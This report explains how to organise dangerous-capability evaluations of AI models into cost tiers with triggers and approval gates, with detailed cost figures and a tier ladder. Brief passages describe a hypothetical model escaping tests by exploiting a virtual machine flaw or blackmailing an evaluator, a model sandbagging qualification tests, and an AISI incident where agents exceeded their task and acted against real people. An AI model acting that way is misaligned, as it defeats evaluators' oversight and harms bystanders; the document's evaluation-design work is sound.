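# Organising dangerous-capability evaluations by cost, with approval for expensive elicitation

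## Why arrange dangerous-capability evaluations by cost?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something, or help someone do something, that could cause severe harm. Developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent evaluators also run some. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that its members usually test for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI research that AI systems do on their own.

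The tests vary widely in form. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with a US government testing centre, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale has run it on roughly 30 models. At the other extreme, an evaluator recruits people with no training in biology, gives some of them access to a model, and measures how much better they do than the rest on a harmless task that stands in for part of a weapons project.

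Developers have tied decisions to the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and studies how to test them, lists such thresholds among the features shared by twelve developers' policies. A typical threshold is reached when a model would enable someone without technical expertise to build a chemical or biological weapon. The potential harm is very large, and one definition of catastrophic risk that METR offers is thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

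When a model crosses a threshold, some developers' policies commit them to particular safeguards or stronger security, while others have them reassess the risk with safeguards in place and then decide about release. Such commitments are commonly called "if-then commitments", a term used in a 2025 call for research on evaluations from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. For example, if a model reaches the threshold, the developer might have to improve its security or stop training more powerful models until protections are ready. None of these measures help if the test misses a capability that the model has.

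### What elicitation changes

A score depends on both the model and how much effort the tester put into elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, more compute, repeated attempts or further training.

In a capture-the-flag task, a standard exercise in computer security, the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable practice machine and find a secret string of text. A tester might first give a model the task as a single chat message. The model describes a plausible attack but fails because it has no way to carry it out. The tester then adds a command line, so that the model can scan the machine and run code. It tries an attack, hits an error and runs out of tokens. (A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word, and evaluators usually cap how many a model may use on one attempt.) If the tester raises the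 cap substantially and lets the model continue after a wrong answer, it can read the error, try something else and may eventually submit the right string. The tester would then have opposite results for the same model.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured this effect by testing up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks. The researchers set token caps ten to a thousand times higher than usual and, on most of the benchmarks, let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Larger caps raised scores substantially in cybersecurity, mathematics and several other fields. One of the cyber tests is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

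More compute does not improve results on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. In the cyber tests and half of the other runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was right. This feedback seems fair for cyber tasks, because a real attacker can generally see whether a break-in has worked. On written exam questions, it probably overstates what the model could do alone.

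Elicitation takes more than tokens. Some developers keep versions of a model with most of its refusals removed, because a motivated user might remove them.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A developer who looked only at the 5% result could wrongly conclude that the model is below a capability threshold.

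### Why neither extreme works

Developers lack the time and money to test every version of every model with full effort, though that would seem the safe course if effort changes the results. In March 2024, METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm by acting autonomously, designed for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. METR took $2 million as a reasonable ceiling for one round. At that price, ten rounds a year would cost $20 million, and METR thought that spending much more might strain the smallest frontier developers. The protocol also covers only one family of risks. Trials with human participants would add to the cost, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers could run them for every model.

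New model versions keep arriving. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the testing company Gray Swan, held 78 model reports in November 2026, and the two newest, on models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were dated one day apart. Some developers also want to test snapshots from the middle of training, which adds to the testing load.

The opposite policy is to give every version only a quick automated test. A developer can finish that in days, but the test will sometimes clear a model that has the capability (a false negative). There is reason to expect this problem to grow, because AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones did. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, with an 80% success rate. With a cap of 50 million tokens, it could complete tasks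 that take about 4 hours at the same success rate. A cheap test with a fixed cap can therefore underestimate models by more with each generation.

An unnecessary expensive test wastes money and some weeks, which is less serious than missing a capability and possibly putting a dangerous model into public use. The Frontier Model Forum therefore concludes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further testing.

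### Tiers, triggers and gates

Arranging evaluations by cost is an attempt to get out of this bind by spending heavily only where a cheaper result gives some reason to. The arrangement has three parts:

- A **tier** is a group of evaluations of similar cost and effort, which evaluators run before or after other groups.
- A **trigger** is a score, event or date that sends a model to a more expensive tier.
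- A **gate** is a point at which a run may not start or continue until a named person or body approves it.

Suppose a developer runs automated question sets on every version of a model. A version moves to the second tier if it scores well above the last fully tested model, or if six months have passed since that testing. There it gets tools, large token budgets and many attempts at realistic tasks. If it does well, the next step is a third tier, perhaps a trial with human participants. Before the trial begins, a named official considers its price, the security of the test environment and the decision the result would inform, then approves or refuses the trial.

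A trigger fixed in advance prevents a team under deadline pressure from quietly skipping an expensive test. A gate guards against the risk that the test itself will waste money or do damage. An official may therefore refuse a run that a trigger requires. If so, the developer still does not know whether the model has the capability, and should not treat the refusal as a pass.

Tiers of evaluations rank tests by cost. In this field, "tier" can also mean a level of danger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses it this way for the risk tiers that AI providers define in advance under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

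### Where the idea came from

METR's 2024 protocol is the first of two main sources for the design. The evaluation team first improves the model's performance on practice tasks through further training, better prompts and changes to the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions for working in steps. The team then runs the model on separate test tasks, with a compute budget of at least twice the cost of the human labour the task would need.

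METR sorted the tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level L holds tasks that take between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes, so level 0 runs from one to four minutes and level 6 from about 64 to 256 hours. METR averages the success rates within each level, adds the averages to get S, and converts S into a "horizon" of H = 4^S / 60 hours. In one worked example, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at levels 0 to 4 and on none above, so S is 3.34 and H is about 1.7 hours.

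A developer would adjust the horizon upwards for possible later improvements and compare it with thresholds for particular actions, such as keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), using the model internally, releasing it or building a stronger successor. METR felt able to defend only one very cautious bound. It thought any of these actions was unlikely to carry a risk of catastrophe above 0.1% if the horizon was below one hour.

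METR called its evaluations relatively expensive and wanted cheaper approximations with a known relationship to the full version, so that evaluators could keep the full version for the highest stakes. It did not divide its tests into tiers, but two of its working rules already make a model far below the threshold cheaper to clear than one close to it. Evaluators may cut short the hardest tasks when a model is obviously unlikely to succeed. And if the 95% confidence interval around a score still includes the threshold, they must run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold.

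One premise of the protocol is now outdated. In 2024 METR saw little point in spending far more on a task than a person would cost, because AI agents did not make good use of the extra compute. By March 2026 AISI, working with the security company Irregular, had found that recent models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual on cyber tasks. The full version of the test has therefore become more expensive, which strengthens the case for running a cheap stage first.

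The other source, a post on the online forum LessWrong titled *Protecting against sudden capability jumps during training*, focuses on safety. It describes a hypothetical model that abruptly gains dangerous skills in the middle of training and then escapes through the tests themselves, by exploiting a flaw in a virtual machine or blackmailing a human evaluator. To reduce this risk, the post proposes phased testing, in which developers start with tests that give the model very few ways to affect the outside world, then add more step by step.

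A commenter on the post made the link with cost, pointing out that the most restricted tests are cheaper anyway, so developers can use their results to decide whether thorough tests are worth running. The commenter suggests starting with very cheap qualification tests, and says a model that fails them is very unlikely to have made a jump in capability. Tightly restricted tests then check whether the model is too dangerous to examine thoroughly, and the thorough measurement comes last. Developers would run the first two kinds all the time, begin the thorough tests once a model passes the qualification tests, and stop if it turns out to be too dangerous. The qualification test works as a trigger, though the comment doesn't call it one. The danger test is close to a gate, but it stops testing based on a score and doesn't require anyone's approval.

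The thread also contains two objections that still apply. One commenter notes that testing may not stay both cheap and safe for long, since isolating a capable model on a shielded computer cluster under heavy monitoring would itself be costly. The post's author also concedes that phased testing does not work on a model that pretends to be weaker than it is, because the model would deliberately fail the qualification test and never reach the thorough one.

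### What published practice covers

No standard bears the name of cost-tiered evaluation, and published practice covers some of its parts much better than others.

Tiers are the best-established part of this approach. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers first comparing a new model with older ones on automated tests, then checking for specific skills that experts regard as bottlenecks to causing harm, and finally simulating large parts of an attack. It adds that real assessments often run these steps in parallel or go back and forth between them. The EU code, as summarised by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, has a similar structure, with lighter evaluations at "trigger points" during development and a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

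Rules for moving between tiers tend to be loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to run in-depth evaluations if preliminary ones cannot rule out a hazardous capability, but faults the developer for not showing that its elicitation would match what a real attacker might try. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that evaluators set the level of elicitation in advance, based on the sophistication of the attacker they have in mind. This was still only a recommendation in August 2026, which suggests that the matter is unsettled.

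The deeper gap is in the evidence for using cheap results to decide when to run costly evaluations. Open Philanthropy treated this as an open question in its 2025 call for research, and AISI has since listed estimating high-budget performance from cheaper runs among its own open questions.

Outside evaluators often get limited access to a model and little time with it, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator who can only send prompts cannot retrain the model, even when a trigger requires it.

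Approval gates are the least documented part of this arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum describes named decision-makers with authority over deployment and further training, which is different from authority over whether a hazardous evaluation may start. The nearest published case followed an accident during a cyber evaluation at AISI, when agents with internet access went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests.

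## What does an evaluation cost, and what drives the price?

For most evaluations, a developer can estimate the bill in advance with a short formula:

cost = tasks × attempts × (tokens × price + machine time + grading) + task building + people

The brackets hold the cost of one attempt at one task, which is the number of tokens the model uses times the price per token, plus computer rental and the cost of marking the result. The evaluator pays this for every attempt at every task. The evaluator pays to build the tasks only once, so that cost per model falls as more models are tested on them. The last term covers experts who probe the model or mark its work, and any group of people whose results the evaluator compares with the model's.

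Token costs can grow quickly, as one of AISI's cyber tests shows. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model 5 attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, for a total of 355 attempts. A model could use at most 890 million tokens with a cap of 2.5 million per attempt, or 17.75 billion with the cap of 50 million that applied in their data. If tokens cost an average of $1 per million, counting input and output together, testing one model would cost at most about $890 with the lower cap and $17,750 with the higher one.

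The actual bill would be lower because an attempt ends as soon as the model submits the right string. Grading adds almost nothing here, since a program only has to compare two pieces of text.

### Tokens and their price

The assumed $1 is well below the list prices of leading models. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* gives June 2026 prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and $10 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable. An agent's average price per token is close to the input price because most of its tokens are input: the scaffold typically resends the whole history of the attempt to the model at each step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction-company finance, about 97% of the tokens were input.

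Resending the history makes long attempts disproportionately expensive. If each step adds 500 tokens, the model reads 500 tokens at step 1, 1,000 at step 2 and 500n at step n, for a total of 500 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps. A hundred steps take about 2.5 million tokens and two hundred take about 10 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost. Evaluators can limit this growth by having the model summarise its earlier steps, as AISI's main setup does once the history passes 130,000 tokens.

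In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to three hours on each of 77 computing tasks. The third hour accounted for 51% of the spending and 21% of the solutions.

However, providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored in a cache, roughly a tenth of the normal price according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The average price per token of a long attempt can therefore fall below the list price for input.

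How far it falls depends on the model. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) ran fourteen models on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. An average attempt by Claude Fable 5.2 used 211 million tokens and cost $105, or about $0.50 per million. An average attempt by GPT-6 Astra used 89 million tokens and cost $235, or about $2.64 per million. The ceiling for AISI's cyber test with the 50-million cap would be about $8,800 at the Fable rate and $47,000 at the Astra rate. At the undiscounted list prices that *CFAgentBench* gives for Claude Opus 4.8, it would be about $99,000. The worked example uses $17,750, a round figure within this very wide range.

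A model with a higher price per token can still cost less to run if it needs fewer tokens. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, estimated that GPT-6 Astra, despite its higher listed prices, cost less than Claude Opus 5 on every platform. The estimate assumes that 90% of the input came from a cache. An evaluator will therefore learn more about the cost of a run from a few trial attempts than from a price list.

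### Machines, grading, tasks and people

Machine time matters most when the task itself involves training models. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks, allows eight hours per task on one to six H100s, a type of graphics processor (GPU) common in AI data centres. One pass through the tasks takes 56 to 336 GPU-hours, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the site of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. At the article's assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that costs $140 to $840. At Amazon's September 2026 list price of $6.88, as quoted in *AIProver* (2026), it would cost about $385 to $2,310. Both ranges exclude the cost of tokens.

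Grading takes a lot of money or compute when another model has to read long work. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether agents can replicate published AI research. Grading one attempt at a paper with OpenAI's o3-mini costs about $66, or $10 in a reduced version that doesn't run the code. With the larger o1 as grader, Hugging Face puts the cost at about $830 per paper. In *GISTBench* (2026), a test of how well models work out users' interests, grading a small model's answers took 108 GPU-hours, twice as many as producing them.

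Building the tasks can cost more than running them. *DRBench Pro* (2026), which tests research agents, spent $1,611 on model calls to build 144 cases and $261 to run Claude Opus 5 on them. Much of the expense comes from discarded work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can be led into harmful actions, spent $1,224 on model calls and kept 150 of 1,046 scored candidates.

Neither sum includes staff time, which is probably the larger expense when specialists write the tasks. Cole and colleagues recruited task writers with a master's degree or doctorate, ten years' experience, or both, and required three human reviewers to approve each task. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks and 26 made it into the benchmark.

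The cost of people has to be estimated from the hours they worked. *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research agents, reports that its doctoral-level expert baseline took about 39 hours, but gives no price. RE-Bench's human comparison group made 71 attempts. If we assume that each attempt took the full eight hours and that the experts earned $100 an hour, the group would have cost about $57,000. That is many times the machine cost of one model's pass.

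Token prices don't help estimate what expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) charge, or what a laboratory trial costs, including participants' time, premises, materials and supervision. One indication of the scale of automated red-teaming is Engadget's report that OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work on many kinds of request. At $2.50 to $6.88 per GPU-hour, that would be worth $1.75 million to $4.8 million. But the search tested safeguards, so it is a poor guide to the cost of testing capability.

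### What evaluators have paid

Several detailed public accounts of evaluation costs cover ordinary skills such as coding and web browsing. Their prices also apply to dangerous-capability evaluations that use the same kind of agent, because the cost formula does not depend on which skill is tested.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, one of the largest accounts of evaluation costs. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, later worked out what individual runs on that leaderboard had cost, and Hugging Face compiled estimates for several other benchmarks. In the table, a "pass" is one agent going through all the tasks once.

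| Evaluation | What the figure covers | Models and prices | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 attempts at single tasks | Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, at September 2025 prices | About $40,000 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| GAIA | One pass through 165 questions that need web search and reasoning | Models on the leaderboard, mostly from 2025; maximum is before caching discounts | Median $140, maximum $2,829 | Ndzomga |
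| PaperBench | One pass through 20 papers, with grading | o1 as agent, o3-mini as grader | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| MLE-Bench | One pass through 75 data-science competitions, 24 hours each | o1-preview, with GPUs at $1.50 an hour | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| RE-Bench | GPU time for one pass, without tokens | H100s at $2.50 an hour | $140 to $840 | Hugging Face |

The mix of costs differs between benchmarks. On PaperBench, the agent's tokens cost about $8,000 and grading costs $1,320. On MLE-Bench, 1,800 hours of GPU time cost $2,700, about half the total, and using a cheaper model would not reduce that amount.

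It is unclear which model cost $2,829 to run on GAIA. Hugging Face attributes that cost to OpenAI's o3, with a score of 28.5%. But in January 2026 *GAIA Benchmark*, the leaderboard's own page, listed o3 at $136 with a score of 32.7%, and Claude Opus 4.1 at $1,307 with a score of 28.5%. The $2,829 may be the cost of that same Claude run without caching discounts.

The average attempt in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost less than $2, though costs varied widely. Ndzomga found that one coding task could cost 8 cents or $32, depending on the model and scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on 300 web-browsing tasks would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined, so they used a cheaper model instead.

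By late 2026, testing a single model on a single benchmark could cost more than the whole leaderboard's budget. Cole and colleagues gave each model eight attempts at each of their 26 tasks. At $235 per attempt, GPT-6 Astra cost about $48,800, excluding hardware. All fourteen models cost roughly $216,000 for 2,912 attempts, an average of $74 per attempt. The tasks are far longer than those on the earlier leaderboard, so the costs are not directly comparable, but they give a fair indication of what evaluators now pay to test agents on work that takes many hours.

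### Why spending more does not always raise the score

Some of the extra spending doesn't improve the score. On the web-browsing tasks, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold and $171 for GPT-5 with another, and the cheaper combination scored two percentage points higher. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4 reached 64.9% for $666 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64.2% for $122, both with the same scaffold and a high reasoning setting. That difference is one correct answer out of 165 questions.

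Faults in the test can also waste money. In about 40% of the failed attempts that Kapoor and colleagues examined on three benchmarks, the agent had hit an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. In those cases, a larger budget only lets the agent spend longer on a task it may be unable to finish.

Extra reasoning may not help either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. This is weaker evidence against large budgets than it looks, because the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, while agents now use millions. Cole and colleagues tested much larger increases on six newer models by varying the time limit, and every model scored higher with more time.

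As with the medical questions in AISI's study, larger token budgets barely improved scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that an extra 14 million tokens per attempt raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points. At $1 per million tokens, with 100 tasks and 5 attempts at each, that extra allowance could cost up to $7,000 per model.

A high cost doesn't prove that elicitation was thorough. In Cole and colleagues' results, Grok 4.7 cost $146 per attempt and scored 7%, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $52 and scored 41%. A developer who sorts evaluations into tiers by cost alone could place a wasteful test above a more thorough one. It makes more sense to group tests by the number of tokens, the number of attempts and the tools the model is allowed, and then record what each test costs for each model.

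### What repeats do to the bill

Most of the figures in the table cover one attempt at each task. Eight attempts would multiply everything inside the formula's brackets by eight. Hugging Face calculates that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would then cost about $320,000, and one agent's evaluation on PaperBench more than $75,000. The cost of task building and the human comparison group would not change.

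Evaluators have good reason to pay for repeat runs because agents perform inconsistently. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance can drop from 60% to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Princeton University's *HAL* reports that the leaderboard's team has since stopped adding new models, and Hugging Face says the team did so to work on reliability.

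How useful the repeats are depends on the question. If the evaluator wants a precise average, averaging eight attempts reduces the random error from variation between attempts by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. It doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Cole and colleagues found that scores varied far more between tasks than between attempts, so adding tasks would probably have improved precision more than adding attempts.

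The average score may be the wrong measure of a dangerous capability, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success. When Cole and colleagues counted the best of eight attempts at each task, the scores of the seven strongest models rose by about 14 to 18 percentage points. An evaluator who had paid for only one attempt at each task would have missed this increase.

Running fewer tasks can reduce the cost of an evaluation. Ndzomga's method drops 44% to 70% of tasks and still ranks agents in nearly the same order. It predicts their scores less well than their ranking, which matters when a developer has to compare a score with a threshold.

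### Price trends

The cost of testing is moving in two directions at once. Gundlach and colleagues combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks, covering science questions, competition mathematics and software repair. For each benchmark, they fitted a model of the form

log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × performance + c × time

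where performance is the score on a stretched scale (the log-odds) and c gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed level of performance. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

Both can be true because a new record usually takes more computation. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computation falls to a tenth, but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much computation. The record-setting run then costs ten times as much as the previous one.

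The yearly fall has a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5 times for the science questions and 5.3 to 25.9 times for mathematics. For software repair, the interval is 0.7 to 32 times, so there may have been no fall at all. The rise at the frontier is even less certain, because the samples of record-setting models contain only five to seven models per benchmark. The study also stops in November 2025 and leaves out newer benchmarks built around long agent tasks, which it describes as becoming prohibitively expensive.

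Because of the frontier trend, a developer's fixed yearly budget buys less testing of the newest models each year. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year.

Developers have a reason to pay for expensive tests anyway, because the price of a fixed capability is falling. Suppose a model shows a dangerous cyber skill only when the evaluator spends the full $17,750 of the worked example. If the trend of a 5- to 10-fold price drop each year also held for cyber tasks, which is uncertain, the same performance would cost about $1,800 to $3,600 a year later and less than $750 the year after that. An expensive result today could then be an early warning of what attackers with small budgets will be able to do.

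## What does each tier test?

The ladder has five tiers, numbered 0 to 4, and is a synthesis of published practice rather than any one organisation's scheme. Each step up involves more effort to bring out what a model can do, through more tokens, more attempts, better tools and, at the top, groups of human participants.

"Pass" and "fail" are confusing labels for these tests because a high score is evidence of a dangerous capability. The table therefore lists what low and high scores mean.

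| Tier | Question | What it takes | A low result shows | A high result shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Desk screening | Could this model be more dangerous than those already tested? | Staff time, training records, existing scores | It is probably no more capable than earlier models | It needs testing | Skills that training compute and general scores don't predict |
| 1. Questions and short tasks | Does the model have the knowledge and basic skills? | Days of automated runs, plus experts to write the questions | It probably lacks something the harmful work requires | It has the knowledge, which it may not be able to use | Whether it can carry out a long piece of work |
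| 2. Multi-step tasks | Can the model use tools to do one part of the work? | Practice environments and up to a few million tokens per attempt | It can't do that part with this much effort | It can do that part alone | What a larger budget would add, or whether it can join the parts together |
| 3. Frontier elicitation | What is the most the model can do? | Tens of millions of tokens per attempt, engineers, red-teamers, low-refusal versions, a secure environment | A skilled attacker would probably fail with it too, for now | It has the capability in test conditions | How much it helps a particular person, or how it fares against real defenders |
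| 4. Uplift trials and laboratory studies | How much better do people do with the model's help? | Participants, premises, supervision, months of work | These people gained little from this model | People like these gain a real advantage | What better-trained users or newer models would achieve |

The token figures follow AISI's cyber tests, which usually allow 2.5 million tokens per attempt in cheaper runs and 50 or 100 million in expensive ones. Other fields would need their own figures.

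### How the ladder compares with other classifications

The closest published scheme is the Frontier Model Forum's, which has three types of assessment. Relative capability assessments compare a model with older models. Bottleneck assessments test for a skill that an attacker would need, such as laboratory technique. Threat simulations are safe versions of a large part of an attack.

Each type supports a different argument for clearing a model. A developer can argue that the model is weaker than one already judged safe, that a known obstacle would still stop an attacker, or that the whole attack fails when someone tries it. The third argument is the most direct because it doesn't depend on whether experts identified the right obstacle.

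Relative assessments fall in tiers 0 and 1. Bottleneck assessments span several tiers because their methods include question sets, red-teaming and sometimes controlled trials. Threat simulations belong in tier 3 when a model attacks a test network alone, and in tier 4 when novices attempt laboratory work with its help. The Frontier Model Forum says that the line between bottleneck assessments and threat simulations isn't always precise. Its categories are useful for judging what a result proves, but two bottleneck assessments can differ enormously in cost, so the tiers are also needed for budgeting.

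Google's Frontier Safety Framework, like other developers' frameworks, specifies dangerous capabilities rather than grades of testing. Google DeepMind also has a framework for evaluating cyberattack capabilities, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for its tests of skills such as evading detection. Evaluators with a list of capabilities must still decide how thoroughly to test each one. For example, they could test evasion with a set of written questions or with a long attack on a simulated network.

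### Tier 0: desk screening

At this tier the evaluator works mainly from training plans and scores that the development team already has. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers set a threshold for training compute, counted in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and exempt models below it from dangerous-capability assessments unless those models have specialised abilities. A model trained mainly on biological sequences is one exception, because it could be small and still very good at the work that causes concern.

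Another reason compute is an imperfect guide is that training methods improve. If a new method gets twice as much out of each unit of compute, a model at 60% of the threshold will perform like an older one at 120%. Screeners therefore also ask whether the training run uses new algorithms or a new architecture, whether the model will handle new kinds of input, and whether the developer plans it as a flagship product.

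Developers can take some measurements before a model is ready for ordinary tests. One is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If perplexity on scientific writing falls much faster than it did for earlier models, the new model may be gaining scientific knowledge unusually quickly.

Most models should need no testing beyond this tier. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically exempt those they expect to stay well below the frontier on general reasoning and real-world tasks. This approach can miss a model with ordinary general scores and one unusual ability. For example, a model that scores below the frontier on written tests might still help someone in a laboratory because it can interpret images.

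### Tier 1: questions and short tasks

A recent example is DualChem, released in October 2026. Experts chose its questions, which cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. The questions are ambiguous rather than openly harmful. FedScoop reports that in Scale's own results, models were typically about 50% accurate and the best were about 67% accurate.

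Those scores leave room for improvement, so the test can still separate stronger models from weaker ones. They are harder to interpret as a measure of danger. FedScoop gives no score for human chemists, so it is unclear whether 67% is enough to help a novice. Scale keeps the questions private to stop developers from training on them, which should make the scores more trustworthy than those on widely distributed tests.

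DualChem also tests how models respond to risk. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it had a harmful use, and their willingness to answer didn't depend on how the risks compared with the benefits. This helps a capability test, because refusals are less likely to lower the score. When models do refuse, the evaluator has to count refusals separately from wrong answers, or the score will understate what a model with strong safeguards can do.

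Biology has had such question sets for longer, including LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and WMDP, which covers knowledge that might interest people planning biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Frontier models now outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). A low score on one of these tests is still good evidence that a model lacks knowledge, but nearly every frontier model gets a high score, so a high score has become much less informative.

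For AI research, the Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real bugs reported by software users. Fixing software is only part of research, so the test is better for ruling out that a model can automate research than for showing that it can. A run on a small budget may give nearly the same result, since larger budgets barely helped on the related SWE-Bench Pro.

### Tier 2: multi-step tasks with tools

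At tier 2 the model has to do something rather than describe it. Cyber has the best-developed tests of this kind, and AISI's main collection contains 96 narrow tasks, each built around a particular skill. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute used 70 of them so that it could compare new models with old results:

- 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience.
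- 25 suit a security worker with one to three years' experience.
- 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience.
- 8 suit an expert with more than ten years' experience.

Grading the tasks by human experience makes the result easier to use. If a model solves the first two groups and none of the others, an evaluator can say roughly how experienced an employee it resembles on these tasks.

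Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in the study (anyone can download its weights), performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI then repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks, and GLM-5.2 and the other open model still matched the same closed models. A tier 2 run may therefore be good enough to compare models, even when it underestimates what they could do with more tokens.

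Scoring partial progress adds information when few models finish a task. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and gives credit for each milestone on the way to full control of the target. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran it on Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% but reached the final milestone on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on 20 tasks on average. An evaluator who saw only the 32% might have thought Kimi K3 could finish about a third of the attacks.

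Other fields have fewer clear examples. MLE-Bench's data-science competitions and PaperBench's replications of published studies are multi-step tests of AI research. In biology, an evaluator could ask a model to analyse genetic sequences with specialist software. The general-purpose models that Hong and colleagues studied frequently produced incorrect sequences, while newer systems built for biology make far fewer such errors. So an evaluator who leaves out those tools could clear a model that becomes much more useful once someone connects them.

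The narrow cyber tasks are also becoming too easy for the best models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, even with the 2.5-million cap. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be near saturation, the point at which the best models all score close to the maximum. These tasks can still show that a weak model falls below a capability threshold, but they can't distinguish a model that just crosses the threshold from one far beyond it.

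### Tier 3: frontier elicitation

In Tier 3, evaluators try to find the limit of what a model can do. They use a low-refusal version of the model, which developers may also train further in the skill of concern, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They also improve prompts and scaffolds, often with help from the staff who ran the final stages of training. Expert red-teamers look for approaches that an automated test would miss.

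The aim is to sort failures by cause. Some failures come from a badly written prompt or a broken tool, which an attacker would easily fix. Only failures that persist after skilled people have worked on them are good evidence that the model lacks the capability. The evaluator must also decide which attacker to imitate, because a state agency could retrain a stolen model while a lone amateur would probably rely on published tricks.

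#### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known tier 3 test is "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack mentioned earlier. It is a cyber range, a practice network in which the model must link many steps into one attack. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and each run is limited to 100 million tokens. No model in AISI's study of inference compute finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so with a tier 2 budget they would all have failed, and the only difference between them would have been the number of steps they completed.

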